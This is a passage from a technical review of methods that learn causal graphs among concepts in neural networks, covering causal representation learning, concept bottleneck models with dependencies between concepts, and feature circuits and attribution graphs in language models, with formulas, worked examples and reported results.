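G turns concept strengths into an activation, B_τ contains the effects of concepts τ tokens earlier, N contains the effects between concepts on the same token, and ε_t is independent noise. The arrows in N must form a DAG.

Earlier tokens help determine the direction of the arrows between concepts within a token. Suppose that an earlier concept E affects X but not Y. If X → Y, then E and Y are related through X. If Y → X, then E and Y both point to X, so they are independent unless something else relates them. The theorem therefore requires that two concepts joined within a token have different parents among earlier tokens. It also assumes that the distribution is smooth and never zero, that past concepts change it in sufficiently many different ways, and that the graph is sparse. Under these conditions, choosing the graph with the fewest edges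 that fits the data recovers the concepts up to order and scale, and the whole graph, including the direction of every edge.

On synthetic data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered strengths had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. Song and colleagues then trained their model on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, over 50 million tokens. Their model linked nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81, and "appeals" to a later "affirmed" in legal texts. In three kinds of structured text, the top edge's coefficient was 2.7 to 20 times the standard deviation of all coefficients, compared with less than 1 for ordinary regression on SAE features. This ratio measures how far an edge stands out, not whether it is correct, and a penalty that shrinks the other coefficients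 towards zero would alone raise it.

The theorem also doesn't cover the main examples. They use 3,072 features for an activation of 768 numbers, so the activation cannot determine all the strengths without a further assumption. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not linear, but defend linearity as a useful approximation. Researchers can partly test the approximation by checking how well the equations predict new activations and whether the leftover noise is independent.

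These edges cannot be steps in the model's computation, because they connect features at the same layer. In a transformer, the design of most current language models, each layer computes a token's activation from the previous layer's activations. If the text is fixed, changing a feature on one token cannot make the model recompute another feature at the same layer, on that token or a later one. The edge from "appeals" to "affirmed" may instead describe how courts write judgments, which would make it a claim about the source of the text. Without interventions, the edges are direct evidence only that one feature helps to predict another.

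### Starting from behaviour or computation

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that must change for a language model's behaviour to change. (This is a different Goyal from the one who studied the coloured bars.) In its hypothetical example, a model guesses from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on gender. Gender alone therefore separates two of the model's behaviours, and occupation separates others.

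The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the probability of behaviour c follows p(c | z) ∝ exp(w_c · z), where w_c is a list of weights for that behaviour. This assumption alone determines the concepts only up to a linear mixture and a shift, so they could still be rotated. The second is that each concept has a pair of behaviours such that changing that concept alone can switch some inputs from one behaviour to the other, while changing any other single concept cannot. This removes the mixture. The algorithm learns a small layer on top of the activations and looks for pairs of inputs that have different behaviours but differ in only one concept value.

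In a test with real biographies and Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered gender and occupation with a disentanglement score of 0.86 out of 1. The best pair of SAE features scored 0.76, even though the researchers had used the true labels to choose it. But Goyal and colleagues generated the "behaviour" themselves from gender and occupation, so the test shows that the activations contain both concepts, not that Llama uses them to judge salaries. They also studied the model's own refusals and found two directions that they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They say the one-concept assumption can't be verified there because nobody knows the true concepts. An intervention could still provide evidence, since it would count against the interpretation if changing the "harmfulness" direction alone never turned a refusal into an answer. This would test for an edge from a concept to an output, which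 describes computation, but the method learns no edges between concepts.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, do learn them. A causal abstraction is a smaller causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a larger one. They suppose that neurons influence one another only through a few hidden factors, so that neuron i affects neuron j exactly when some factor k lies between them:

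A_ij = 1 if and only if Q_ik = 1 and R_jk = 1 for some k

Q records which neurons feed each factor, and R records which neurons each factor feeds. Saulus and colleagues prove that the graph over the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the neurons, meaning that setting a neuron and then computing the factors gives the same result as making the matching change to the factors.

Recovering the factors requires each one to have anchors, which are at least one neuron that feeds no other factor and at least one neuron that no other factor feeds. Suppose factor 1 feeds neurons 5 and 6, and factor 2 feeds neurons 6 and 7. A neuron that feeds only factor 1 has arrows to just neurons 5 and 6, which reveals that factor, whereas a neuron that feeds both factors has arrows to all three. If every factor also has at least two parents, the Markov equivalence class of the neuron graph contains only one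 graph, according to an earlier result that Saulus and colleagues build on. That result requires faithfulness and causal sufficiency, the latter meaning that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones.

These edges describe computation, and an experimenter can test them in a network by setting the values of neurons. The other conditions are less clearly met. The main neural network test used 96 neurons from small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The input digits affect all the neurons in the first layer but were not among the 96 recorded variables, so causal sufficiency did not strictly hold. Faithfulness is also doubtful, because each neuron is an exact function of the layer before it, and exact functions can create independencies that the graph does not imply.

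The results are still promising. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects non-linear relations, the factors scored an average of 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7. On synthetic systems, the average correlation with the true factors was 0.83 when at least one of the two sets of equations was linear, and 0.63 when neither was. These tests give more evidence for the recovered concepts than for the dependencies between them. Saulus and colleagues leave for future work whether changing a discovered factor reliably changes a network's behaviour. Their theory also requires knowing the number of factors in advance.

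### From data to a network

Theory can improve a method's design even where its guarantee does not strictly apply. Song and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise of earlier methods because of the rotation problem. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, use a theorem to decide where to apply a sparsity penalty. They show that, under certain conditions, a language model's final activation f(x) is approximately a weighted sum of log-probabilities:

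f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

Here p(z_i | x) contains the probability of each value of concept i given the text x. A log-probability of zero means certainty, so penalising non-zero values, as an SAE does, would favour concepts that are certainly present. Liu and colleagues instead apply the penalty to an approximation of the probabilities. On 27 concepts defined by pairs of texts, their features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with estimates from labelled examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. On 113 classification tasks with few examples, their method often scored higher, but not significantly.

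The theorem also partly answers the objection that a guarantee about how data arise need not hold for a network trained on them. A classifier may discard a property that its task does not require, and no method can then recover that property from its activations. Liu and colleagues derive a link between the process that generates the data and the trained network from the way language models learn to predict the next token. One of their conditions is that the output directions for different tokens span the whole activation space, which is easy to check from the model's weights. Another is that the text leaves almost no doubt about any concept. Ambiguous sentences violate this condition, and nobody can measure it without knowing the concepts.

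This link concerns nodes, and the objection is stronger for edges. A network could encode "truck" and "wheel" exactly as the theorem describes and still compute "truck" from "wheel", even though "wheel" depends on "truck" in the process that produced the photographs. It could also compute each separately from the pixels.

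## Learning dependencies among named concepts (2024–2026)

When people name the concepts and label examples of them, the graph's nodes don't have to be recovered from activations, so only the edges are left to learn. Researchers added edges to concept bottleneck models (CBMs) mainly so that correcting one concept would also update related ones. In a plain CBM, correcting a concept can change the label but leaves every other concept as it was. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler for which the model has missed "yellow primary colour". Setting that concept to true makes the right species more likely. It should also make "yellow crown" more likely, but in a plain CBM someone has to correct the crown separately, which quickly becomes laborious with 112 bird concepts.

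### Spreading a correction through a covariance

A stochastic CBM (SCBM) treats the concepts as jointly uncertain. It gives each concept a logit, η = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the concept is present, so a logit of zero means a probability of one half. For an image x, the network predicts an expected value for each logit and a covariance for each pair:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

N is the Gaussian distribution for several variables, μ(x) lists the expected logits and Σ(x) contains the covariances. When a person corrects the concepts in a set S, the model updates the expected logits of the remaining concepts, R:

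new μ_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

Here η′_S contains the corrected logits. Suppose one concept is corrected and one remains, and their logits each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The formula then adds 0.8 times the shift in the first logit to the expected value of the second. If both logits start at −1 (a probability of 0.27), raising "yellow primary colour" by 2, to +1, raises the expected value of "yellow crown" by 1.6, to 0.6 (a probability of about 0.65). The variance of the second logit also falls, from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because the correction removes some of the uncertainty.

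The user only answers yes or no, so the method needs a rule for how far to move the logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for yes and the 5th for no. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that if the model has already predicted a more extreme value, this rule moves the logit the wrong way, and the related concepts move with it. A very large shift would also override what the network had found in the picture. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore pick the value that best fits the correction within a 99% confidence region around the prediction.

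Covariance is symmetric, so an edge in an SCBM represents a form of co-activation. It differs from the co-activation in the wheel-and-truck table because Σ(x) describes the uncertainty that remains after the network has processed the image. "Wheel" and "truck" could occur together in thousands of photographs and still have almost no covariance on a clear photograph where the network's predictions for both are nearly certain. A strong edge means that errors in the two concepts tend to occur together, which is the relation needed to spread a correction from one to the other. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also offer a version with one Σ for all images, which gives a single graph that people can inspect but was slightly less accurate.

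*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna et al., 2025) adds a covariance Σ to an existing CBM without retraining it. The method freezes the trained model and fits only the part that predicts Σ, which took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 seconds to train an SCBM from scratch. Switching that part off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already approved.

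### Concepts missing from the list

An SCBM can only update named concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., October 2026) adds 20 unnamed "residual" variables to the same Gaussian. These can hold information that is needed to predict the label but missing from the named concepts, like the unnamed units in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model. Unlike those units, the residuals also change when someone corrects a named concept, by the same formula that updates the other named concepts.

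The label predictor might come to rely on the residuals and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, Marcou and colleagues add a training loss that penalises wrong labels predicted after setting every named concept to its true value and updating the residuals accordingly. When they increased the number of residuals to 500, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy unless they used this loss, which made the model respond to corrections about as well as it did with 20 residuals.

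Using only 22 concepts, the residual model identified the species correctly in 68.2% of the bird photographs before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for an SCBM. On AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the residual model reached 91.8% and the SCBM 68.4% using nine of the 85 concepts. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine concepts reached only 76.2%, so the residuals must supply information that the nine concepts leave out.

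It is less clear how much the edges to the residuals contribute, because the main comparisons change the training loss and the number of residuals but do not include a model whose residuals stay fixed when someone corrects a concept. Marcou and colleagues warn that the covariance between concepts and residuals may be small within a single image. On the animal photographs, the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse on average before further corrections improved them. Wrong dependencies could explain the early decline, but so could the percentile rule, which Marcou and colleagues use even though it tends to move some logits the wrong way.

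### Where the arrows come from

Two methods from 2025 replace the covariance with a DAG. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, learn theirs from concept labels, together with the rest of the model. (The similarly named Causal Concept Graphs of 2026 use discovered concepts in a language model.) They set the initial strength of each possible arrow from how uncertain one label remains once the other is known, adjust the strengths during training and remove arrows below a threshold. A penalty discourages loops:

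penalty = trace[(I + (β/k) A∘A)^k] − k

A is the table of arrow strengths, A∘A is the same table with each entry squared, I is the identity matrix, k is the number of concepts and β sets the scale. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, increases whenever a path leads from a concept back to itself. For two concepts with β = 1, the penalty is 0.5 if arrows of strength 1 run in both directions and zero if only one of them is present. In a second version of the model, a causal discovery algorithm infers the arrows from data before training, and they stay fixed during training.

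De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine data with background knowledge to try to make the arrows match causes in the world. The Greedy Equivalence Search algorithm first finds a Markov equivalence class from the concept labels. It leaves a line without an arrowhead where the data cannot determine the direction, as in the chain of rubber, wheel and truck. A language model supplied with relevant documents, such as scientific papers, then either gives each of these lines a direction or removes it as spurious. De Felice and colleagues ask the model each question ten times and take the most common answer. If no concept list exists, a language model writes one and CLIP labels the images, as in label-free CBMs.

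In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) learn one table of connection strengths between concepts, which starts from random numbers and is shared by all images. Training rewards correct labels and penalises the total strength of the connections. Since no dataset contains the true relations, two further losses train the graph's output for each image to match that image better than it matches other images. The procedure does not require the connections to be causal. G-CBM, a different model from 2026, uses discovered concepts instead.

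### Computing one concept from another

In a Causal Concept Graph Model, each concept depends on its parents and on information taken directly from the image. A parent passes on more than a single number. The network computes two lists from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and the parent sends the mixture

v c⁺ + (1 − v) c⁻

where v is the value of the parent. Correcting v to 1 selects c⁺, and the model then recomputes the parent's children, their children and so on. The lists allow higher accuracy, but they can also leak. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that researchers have suggested leakage is inherent in models of this kind. One learned arrow in an image classifier runs from "port" to "dock", and it may carry details of the picture that have nothing to do with ports.

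De Felice and colleagues use a simpler equation, in which each concept is a weighted sum of its parents:

V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j

A separate network chooses the weights θ for each input. Suppose for one patient the weights on "breathlessness" are 0.6 from "bronchitis" and 0.3 from "lung cancer". Correcting "bronchitis" from 0.2 to 1 then raises "breathlessness" by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Because the weights depend on the input, they can also carry information that the parents lack. When De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from a small medical dataset, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0% in a linear CBM but only from 71.4% to 70.8% in their model. They present this as a strength, which it is for prediction, but it also means the named parents explain only part of the child's value.

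Xu and colleagues spread information between concepts by message passing. Each step replaces a concept's value with a weighted combination of its own value and its neighbours', then applies a non-linear function. If two concepts have a connection of strength 1 and no other neighbours, the weighted combination is the average of their values. Before the non-linear function, starting values of (1, 0) become (0.5, 0.5), while correcting the second starting value to 1 gives (1, 1). The model repeats this step three times, so a correction can reach concepts three connections away.

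These designs propagate corrections differently. Suppose the graph is smoker → bronchitis → breathlessness, and a doctor corrects "bronchitis" to present. The two DAG models recompute "breathlessness" but not "smoker", while a covariance model updates both. Leaving "smoker" unchanged would be right if the doctor had given the patient bronchitis, but the doctor has only reported that the patient has it, which makes smoking more likely. De Felice and colleagues argue that updating only a concept's effects prevents spurious correlations from changing other values. That is a good reason to distrust some correlations, but not to ignore the evidence a symptom gives about its cause.

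Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, also spread corrections from causes to effects, using a graph they assume is known. They show that the usual parts of a CBM cannot, in general, give the exact distribution after an intervention, because some causes of the image are unknown. Their approximation is a weighted product of the network's predicted distribution for the concepts and the distribution that the causal graph implies after the intervention. The image can therefore still influence a concept after the graph has updated it.

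### Accuracy and gain per correction

Before any corrections, adding dependencies to a CBM usually makes a small difference. The table gives percentages of correct predictions:

| Model | Data | Plain CBM | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCBM | Birds, 112 concepts | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| SCBM | CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Residual SCBM | Birds, 112 concepts | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| Residual SCBM | Birds, 22 concepts | 47.9 | 68.2 |
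| Causal Concept Graph Model | CelebA, faces | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Causal Concept Graph Model | CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Causally Reliable CBM | CelebA | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Causally Reliable CBM | Chest X-rays | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| Graph CBM | Birds, 112 concepts | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Graph CBM | AwA2, animals | 95.2 | 95.3 |

Only the two figures within a row are comparable, because the networks, concept lists and labels differ between studies. The Causal Concept Graph Model figures, for instance, average over all the concepts as well as the label. The largest gain, on birds with 22 concepts, comes from a model that also has extra unnamed variables. Graph CBMs raised label accuracy on the birds, but their score for predicting the concepts fell from 70.4% to 68.3%. Higher label accuracy therefore doesn't show that the graph improved concept prediction.

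Corrections test the edges better. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the bird concepts one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over the course of the corrections. The area was 0.955 for a plain CBM, 0.967 for an SCBM and 0.968 for their version. The SCBM started about two percentage points behind the plain CBM, so its larger area must come from how it responds to corrections. Training the post-hoc version with corrections raised the area to 0.970.

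On CelebA, Dominici and colleagues found that seven corrections raised accuracy on the uncorrected attributes by about 15 percentage points, or about two points per correction. A plain CBM achieved a similar gain only when every concept was corrected. In the residual model with 22 bird concepts, correcting them all raised species accuracy from 68.2% to above 90%, or about one point per correction on average. De Felice and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report their main results as curves, which show their models generally gaining more than a plain CBM from the same corrections.

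Spreading corrections to related concepts helps most when the network's own predictions are poor. Chen and Zhao found that their model and five others performed similarly on ordinary test images, but when the test images differed from the training images, theirs was substantially better after corrections. Related concepts can also compensate for bad values. When Xu and colleagues corrupted some of the bird concepts, accuracy fell less if those concepts had connections in the graph. *ReCBM* (2026) uses relations between concepts specifically to repair corrupted or unreliable values.

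These gains depend on the person being right. On a synthetic benchmark, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that correcting at most one concept perfectly raised a plain CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%, while a simulated expert's correction raised it to only 89.8%. In a model with edges between concepts, a mistaken correction would spread to other concepts, just as a correct one would. An expert who knows the graph also still has to work out which few concepts to check. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that several causes of a label may carry the same information, so checking all of them wastes time.

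### Arrows in the model and arrows in the world

Dominici and colleagues state that their arrows describe how the model reaches its predictions, not how the data arose. In their example, a model infers smoking from lung cancer, which reverses the biological relation, and then infers heart attacks from smoking.

They tested the arrows in this sense by fixing every concept on the paths between a cause and an effect, then changing the cause. None of the original effect remained in their model, while a plain CBM on CelebA retained 98% of it. The zero follows from the design, because their model computes each concept only from its parents and the image, so the change has no other route. The test confirms that the arrows are faithful to the computation but doesn't show that training chose sensible ones. In one CelebA graph, "wearing lipstick" depends directly on "attractive". In another published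 example, setting "wearing lipstick" to true switches "attractive" on. A single acyclic graph can't contain both dependencies, so the direction of this arrow seems unstable.

The arrows in a Causally Reliable CBM make two claims at once. They describe the model's computation, again by design, and they are supposed to describe causes in the world. De Felice and colleagues tested the second claim on data sampled from published causal networks, on subjects from lung disease to hailstorms, whose true graphs are known. These are the numbers of mistaken edges:

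| Network | True edges | Plain CBM | Data only | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

This is direct evidence about edges, which accuracy figures cannot provide. Using the data alone gave much better results than the plain CBM in most cases, and adding the language model corrected ten more edges in Sachs. But the language model made almost no difference on the two largest networks. It may also do worse on a new problem than it did on the smaller networks, because these networks have long been in the literature and its training text may have included their graphs.

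Background knowledge can override the data, as in an experiment by De Felice and colleagues that coloured all the odd digits green in training and all the even ones green in testing. The causal discovery algorithm found an edge between colour and parity, and the language model removed it. Correcting the digit in the test images then gave about 90% accuracy on parity, a larger improvement than any other model achieved. The removed edge correctly described how the training images arose, because the researchers had coloured the digits by parity, but it was a poor guide to images from elsewhere.

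There is no known correct graph to compare with the one a Graph CBM learns. Xu and colleagues replaced their learned graph with one built from 50 pairs of related concepts listed by ChatGPT, and accuracy on the birds was 77.7%, compared with 77.1% for the learned graph. They take this as a sign that the learned graph is as good as a real one. But it also means that different graphs can predict the label about equally well, so we cannot tell from accuracy which has the right edges. One connection they highlight joins "a loud, harsh cry" to "a raucous call". These describe nearly the same thing, so the edge reflects redundancy in the vocabulary.

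### What names make possible

An expert can challenge an edge between named concepts. De Felice and colleagues give the example of a CBM in which "cough" and "smoker" both point to lung cancer, which could suggest that treating a cough lowers the risk of cancer. A doctor can recognise the mistake and remove the arrow from "cough". A language model can also look up what is known about two named concepts, which it could not do for directions 217 and 305 in a dictionary whose directions have no names.

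The same reliance on names limits what these methods can find. If "road" is missing from the list of concepts, a causal discovery algorithm may draw an arrow between "wheel" and "truck" when "road" produces the relation between them. Chen and Zhao rule this out by assuming causal sufficiency. Residual variables can improve predictions when a concept is missing, but an expert cannot check an edge to a variable that nobody has identified.

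The labels can also create dependencies. In the standard bird dataset, every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels, even if a labeled part, such as the crown, is hidden. Because there are 200 species, the dataset contains at most 200 combinations of labels. An edge learned from them may describe which traits occur together across species, rather than what is visible in the photographs or how a network processes them. Even with perfect labels, the graph would describe the new bottleneck model, not a network trained without these concepts.

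## Tracing discovered concepts from layer to layer (2024–2026)

Since 2024, researchers have explained existing networks by discovering concepts at several layers and calculating how much each one helps to compute the concepts in later layers. Each arrow in the resulting graph represents a claim about the network's computation, whereas a graph of named concepts describes a bottleneck model designed around those concepts. Harradon and colleagues drew an arrow between every pair of concepts at neighbouring levels. The newer methods weight each possible arrow and drop the weak ones, although layer order still determines the direction.

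### Concepts in every layer of an image network

Kowal and colleagues named their graph the Visual Concept Connectome (VCC), after the biological term for a map of the connections in a brain. They build each graph from 50 images of one class to explain how an image network recognises that class.

The method first cuts the images into pieces. ACE does this by colour, so its pieces are the same for every layer. A VCC uses the network's activations, starting at the deepest chosen layer. If the activations there separate a truck from the road, the method uses the next shallower layer to divide the truck, perhaps into wheels and cab, and divides the road separately. It repeats this down to the shallowest layer.

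It then blanks out everything around each piece, enlarges the piece to the network's input size and runs it through the network. At each layer, k-means sorts the pieces into 25 clusters, and the method discards clusters with too few images. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.

To calculate the edge from concept A at one layer to concept B at a later one, Kowal and colleagues adapt TCAV. They fit a concept activation vector v_A that separates pieces of A from random images. For each piece x of B, they then calculate

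S(x) = −∇‖f(h(x)) − q_B‖ · v_A

Here h(x) is the activation at A's layer, f stands for the layers between A and B, and q_B is the centre of B. The gradient is with respect to h(x). S(x) is positive if a small push towards A brings the piece closer to the centre of B. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the accompanying explanation requires it.) The edge weight is the share of pieces for which this happens:

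e(A → B) = (pieces of B with S(x) > 0) / (all pieces of B)

If a push towards "wheel" brings 45 of 50 "truck" pieces closer to the centre of "truck", the weight is 0.9. As in TCAV, the size of each effect doesn't change the weight. A t-test removes edges whose weight doesn't differ significantly from 0.5.

Kowal and colleagues built such a graph for the class "tow truck" from all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. In the ninth layer they found a concept they describe as "wheel on the road", with edges from the eighth-layer concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt. The final layer has one concept for tow trucks and another for their surroundings, including roads, trees and the car being towed, and both strongly influence the class. Similarly, across 50 classes, every network they tested ended with about two concepts per class, usually the object and its background.

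The evidence is better for the nodes than for the edges. Kowal and colleagues suppressed one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. To test the edges, they averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class, and compared this average with the sum of the class scores the network gave the concept's pieces. The two rose together, but they show this only in plots and give no correlation coefficient. A concept with more pieces can also have a higher total because it has more scores to add up. Suppressing "wheel" and measuring the effect on "wheel on the road" would test an edge directly, but they report no such experiment.

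### Weighting edges by their effect on an output

A VCC can contain a strong edge into a concept that hardly affects the network's answer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead start with a particular behaviour of a language model and look for the features and edges that contribute to it. One such behaviour is choosing "is" after "The teacher" but "are" after "The teachers". They measure it as m = log P(are) − log P(is).

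They trained SAEs on three kinds of activation in each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a language model: the outputs of the MLP, the outputs of attention (which moves information between tokens), and the residual stream. Each activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error, and the graph has nodes for the errors as well as the features. The errors make up 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations, and leaving them out would hide how much of a behaviour the features fail to explain.

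A feature's effect is the change in m when its value from the "teachers" sentence replaces its value in the "teacher" sentence. Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d, the estimate is

effect(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u′ − u)

where u′ is the value of u in the other sentence. Suppose that u is higher by 2 in that sentence, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 0.3. The edge weight is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. If u also affects d through a node in between, the method subtracts the effect along that route. In the wheel-and-truck example, this would remove the influence that "wheel" has on "truck" through "axle". The weight also depends on the behaviour, since two features have no edge if the later one does not affect m.

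Gradients predict the effects of some interventions better than others. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested similar estimates for single features in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. The estimates correlated at 0.84 with the measured effects of replacing the values of 1,000 features, and above 0.95 for the 5% of features with the largest effects. But they correlated at 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero. A graph that accurately predicts the effects of replacing features' values may therefore be poor at predicting the effects of setting them to zero.

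In one case, Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M predicts the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". They kept 86 nodes and found two routes. On the first, features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural promote matching verbs. The second starts the same way, but uses features that detect the clause's boundary to move the information to the end of the clause.

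### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not the computation inside it. Because an MLP is non-linear, the effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on which other features are active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which take the same input as an MLP and learn to reproduce its output using sparse features.

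In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The rebuilt output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} a_k D_{k→ℓ}

The list a_k contains the feature strengths at layer k, and each row of D_{k→ℓ} is what one of those features adds at layer ℓ. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

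Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model this way. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they had kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Because the replacement was still too inaccurate to stand in for the original, they added the missing part of every MLP output back in as a fixed error for each prompt they studied. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the denominators that the model uses to normalise its activations.

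With all this fixed, the input to each feature is a plain weighted sum of earlier features, errors and tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the strength of s, and w(s → t) adds up every linear route from s to t that does not pass through another feature. If s has strength 2.0 and the routes add up to 0.4, the edge contributes 0.8 to the input of t. The incoming edges add up to the whole input, which t then compares with its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph.

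Their main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG" (unrelated to directed acyclic graphs). A path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has little direct influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. An attribution graph can therefore include information that attention moved between tokens, but it can't explain why attention moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain the attention patterns too.

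The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Diagrams such as the one for "DAG" simplify the graph further by merging similar features. According to Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method.

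### Checking the graphs by intervening

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour on new sentences, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But some of those nodes were error nodes, each of which can contain much more information than a single feature or neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

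The comparison also depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues included single numbers in the residual stream, whereas Arora and colleagues used neurons inside the MLPs and needed no more of them than SAE features.

The 86-node circuit for "The athlete that the managers like" had a faithfulness of 0.21, so the two readable routes account for only about a fifth of the behaviour. The test also provides little evidence about the edges. It removes nodes but leaves every connection between the remaining ones, whether or not the graph includes it, so a graph with the right nodes would get the same score even if its edges were wrong.

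In a more practical test, Marks and colleagues used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The circuit behind its answers had 67 features. A person inspected them and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote female-associated words. Marks and colleagues then set those 55 to zero. The table gives percentages on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so about 50 is ideal, and the last column is accuracy for the group with the most mistakes:

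| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Bottleneck of named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Discovered features worked better here than named concepts, and after retraining they performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. This is good evidence that the person understood what most of the 55 features did. However, the repair required only a list of influential features, not knowledge of how they affect one another.

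Ameisen and colleagues come closer to testing edges. They strengthen or weaken a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across prompts, the changes generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. Their graphs particularly need this check because the added error terms make the replacement model's output match the original's by construction, even if its mechanism differs.

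The check could still miss an error in the path between two features. A cross-layer feature can act directly on every later layer, so a transcoder might represent the chain "wheel" → "axle" → "truck" as a single edge from "wheel" to "truck". Removing "wheel" would weaken "truck" whether the effect was direct or passed through "axle". If the experimenter also held "axle" fixed, "truck" would weaken only if the effect was direct.

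### Groups of features with a shared role

In attribution graphs, researchers use their judgement to merge similar features. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ACL conference in July 2026) instead groups features by co-activation. The method runs one prompt through Gemma 2 2B and keeps the five strongest SAE features for each token at each layer. It links features in neighbouring layers if their strengths correlate above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After removing features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, it treats each connected set as a group.

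For a question about China's capital, one group represented China and another represented the request for a capital city. Deng and colleagues set the features in one group to zero and raised those in another. When they replaced the China group with the Nigeria group in a question about the language of China, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%. The table shows how often such replacements produced the intended answer:

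| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

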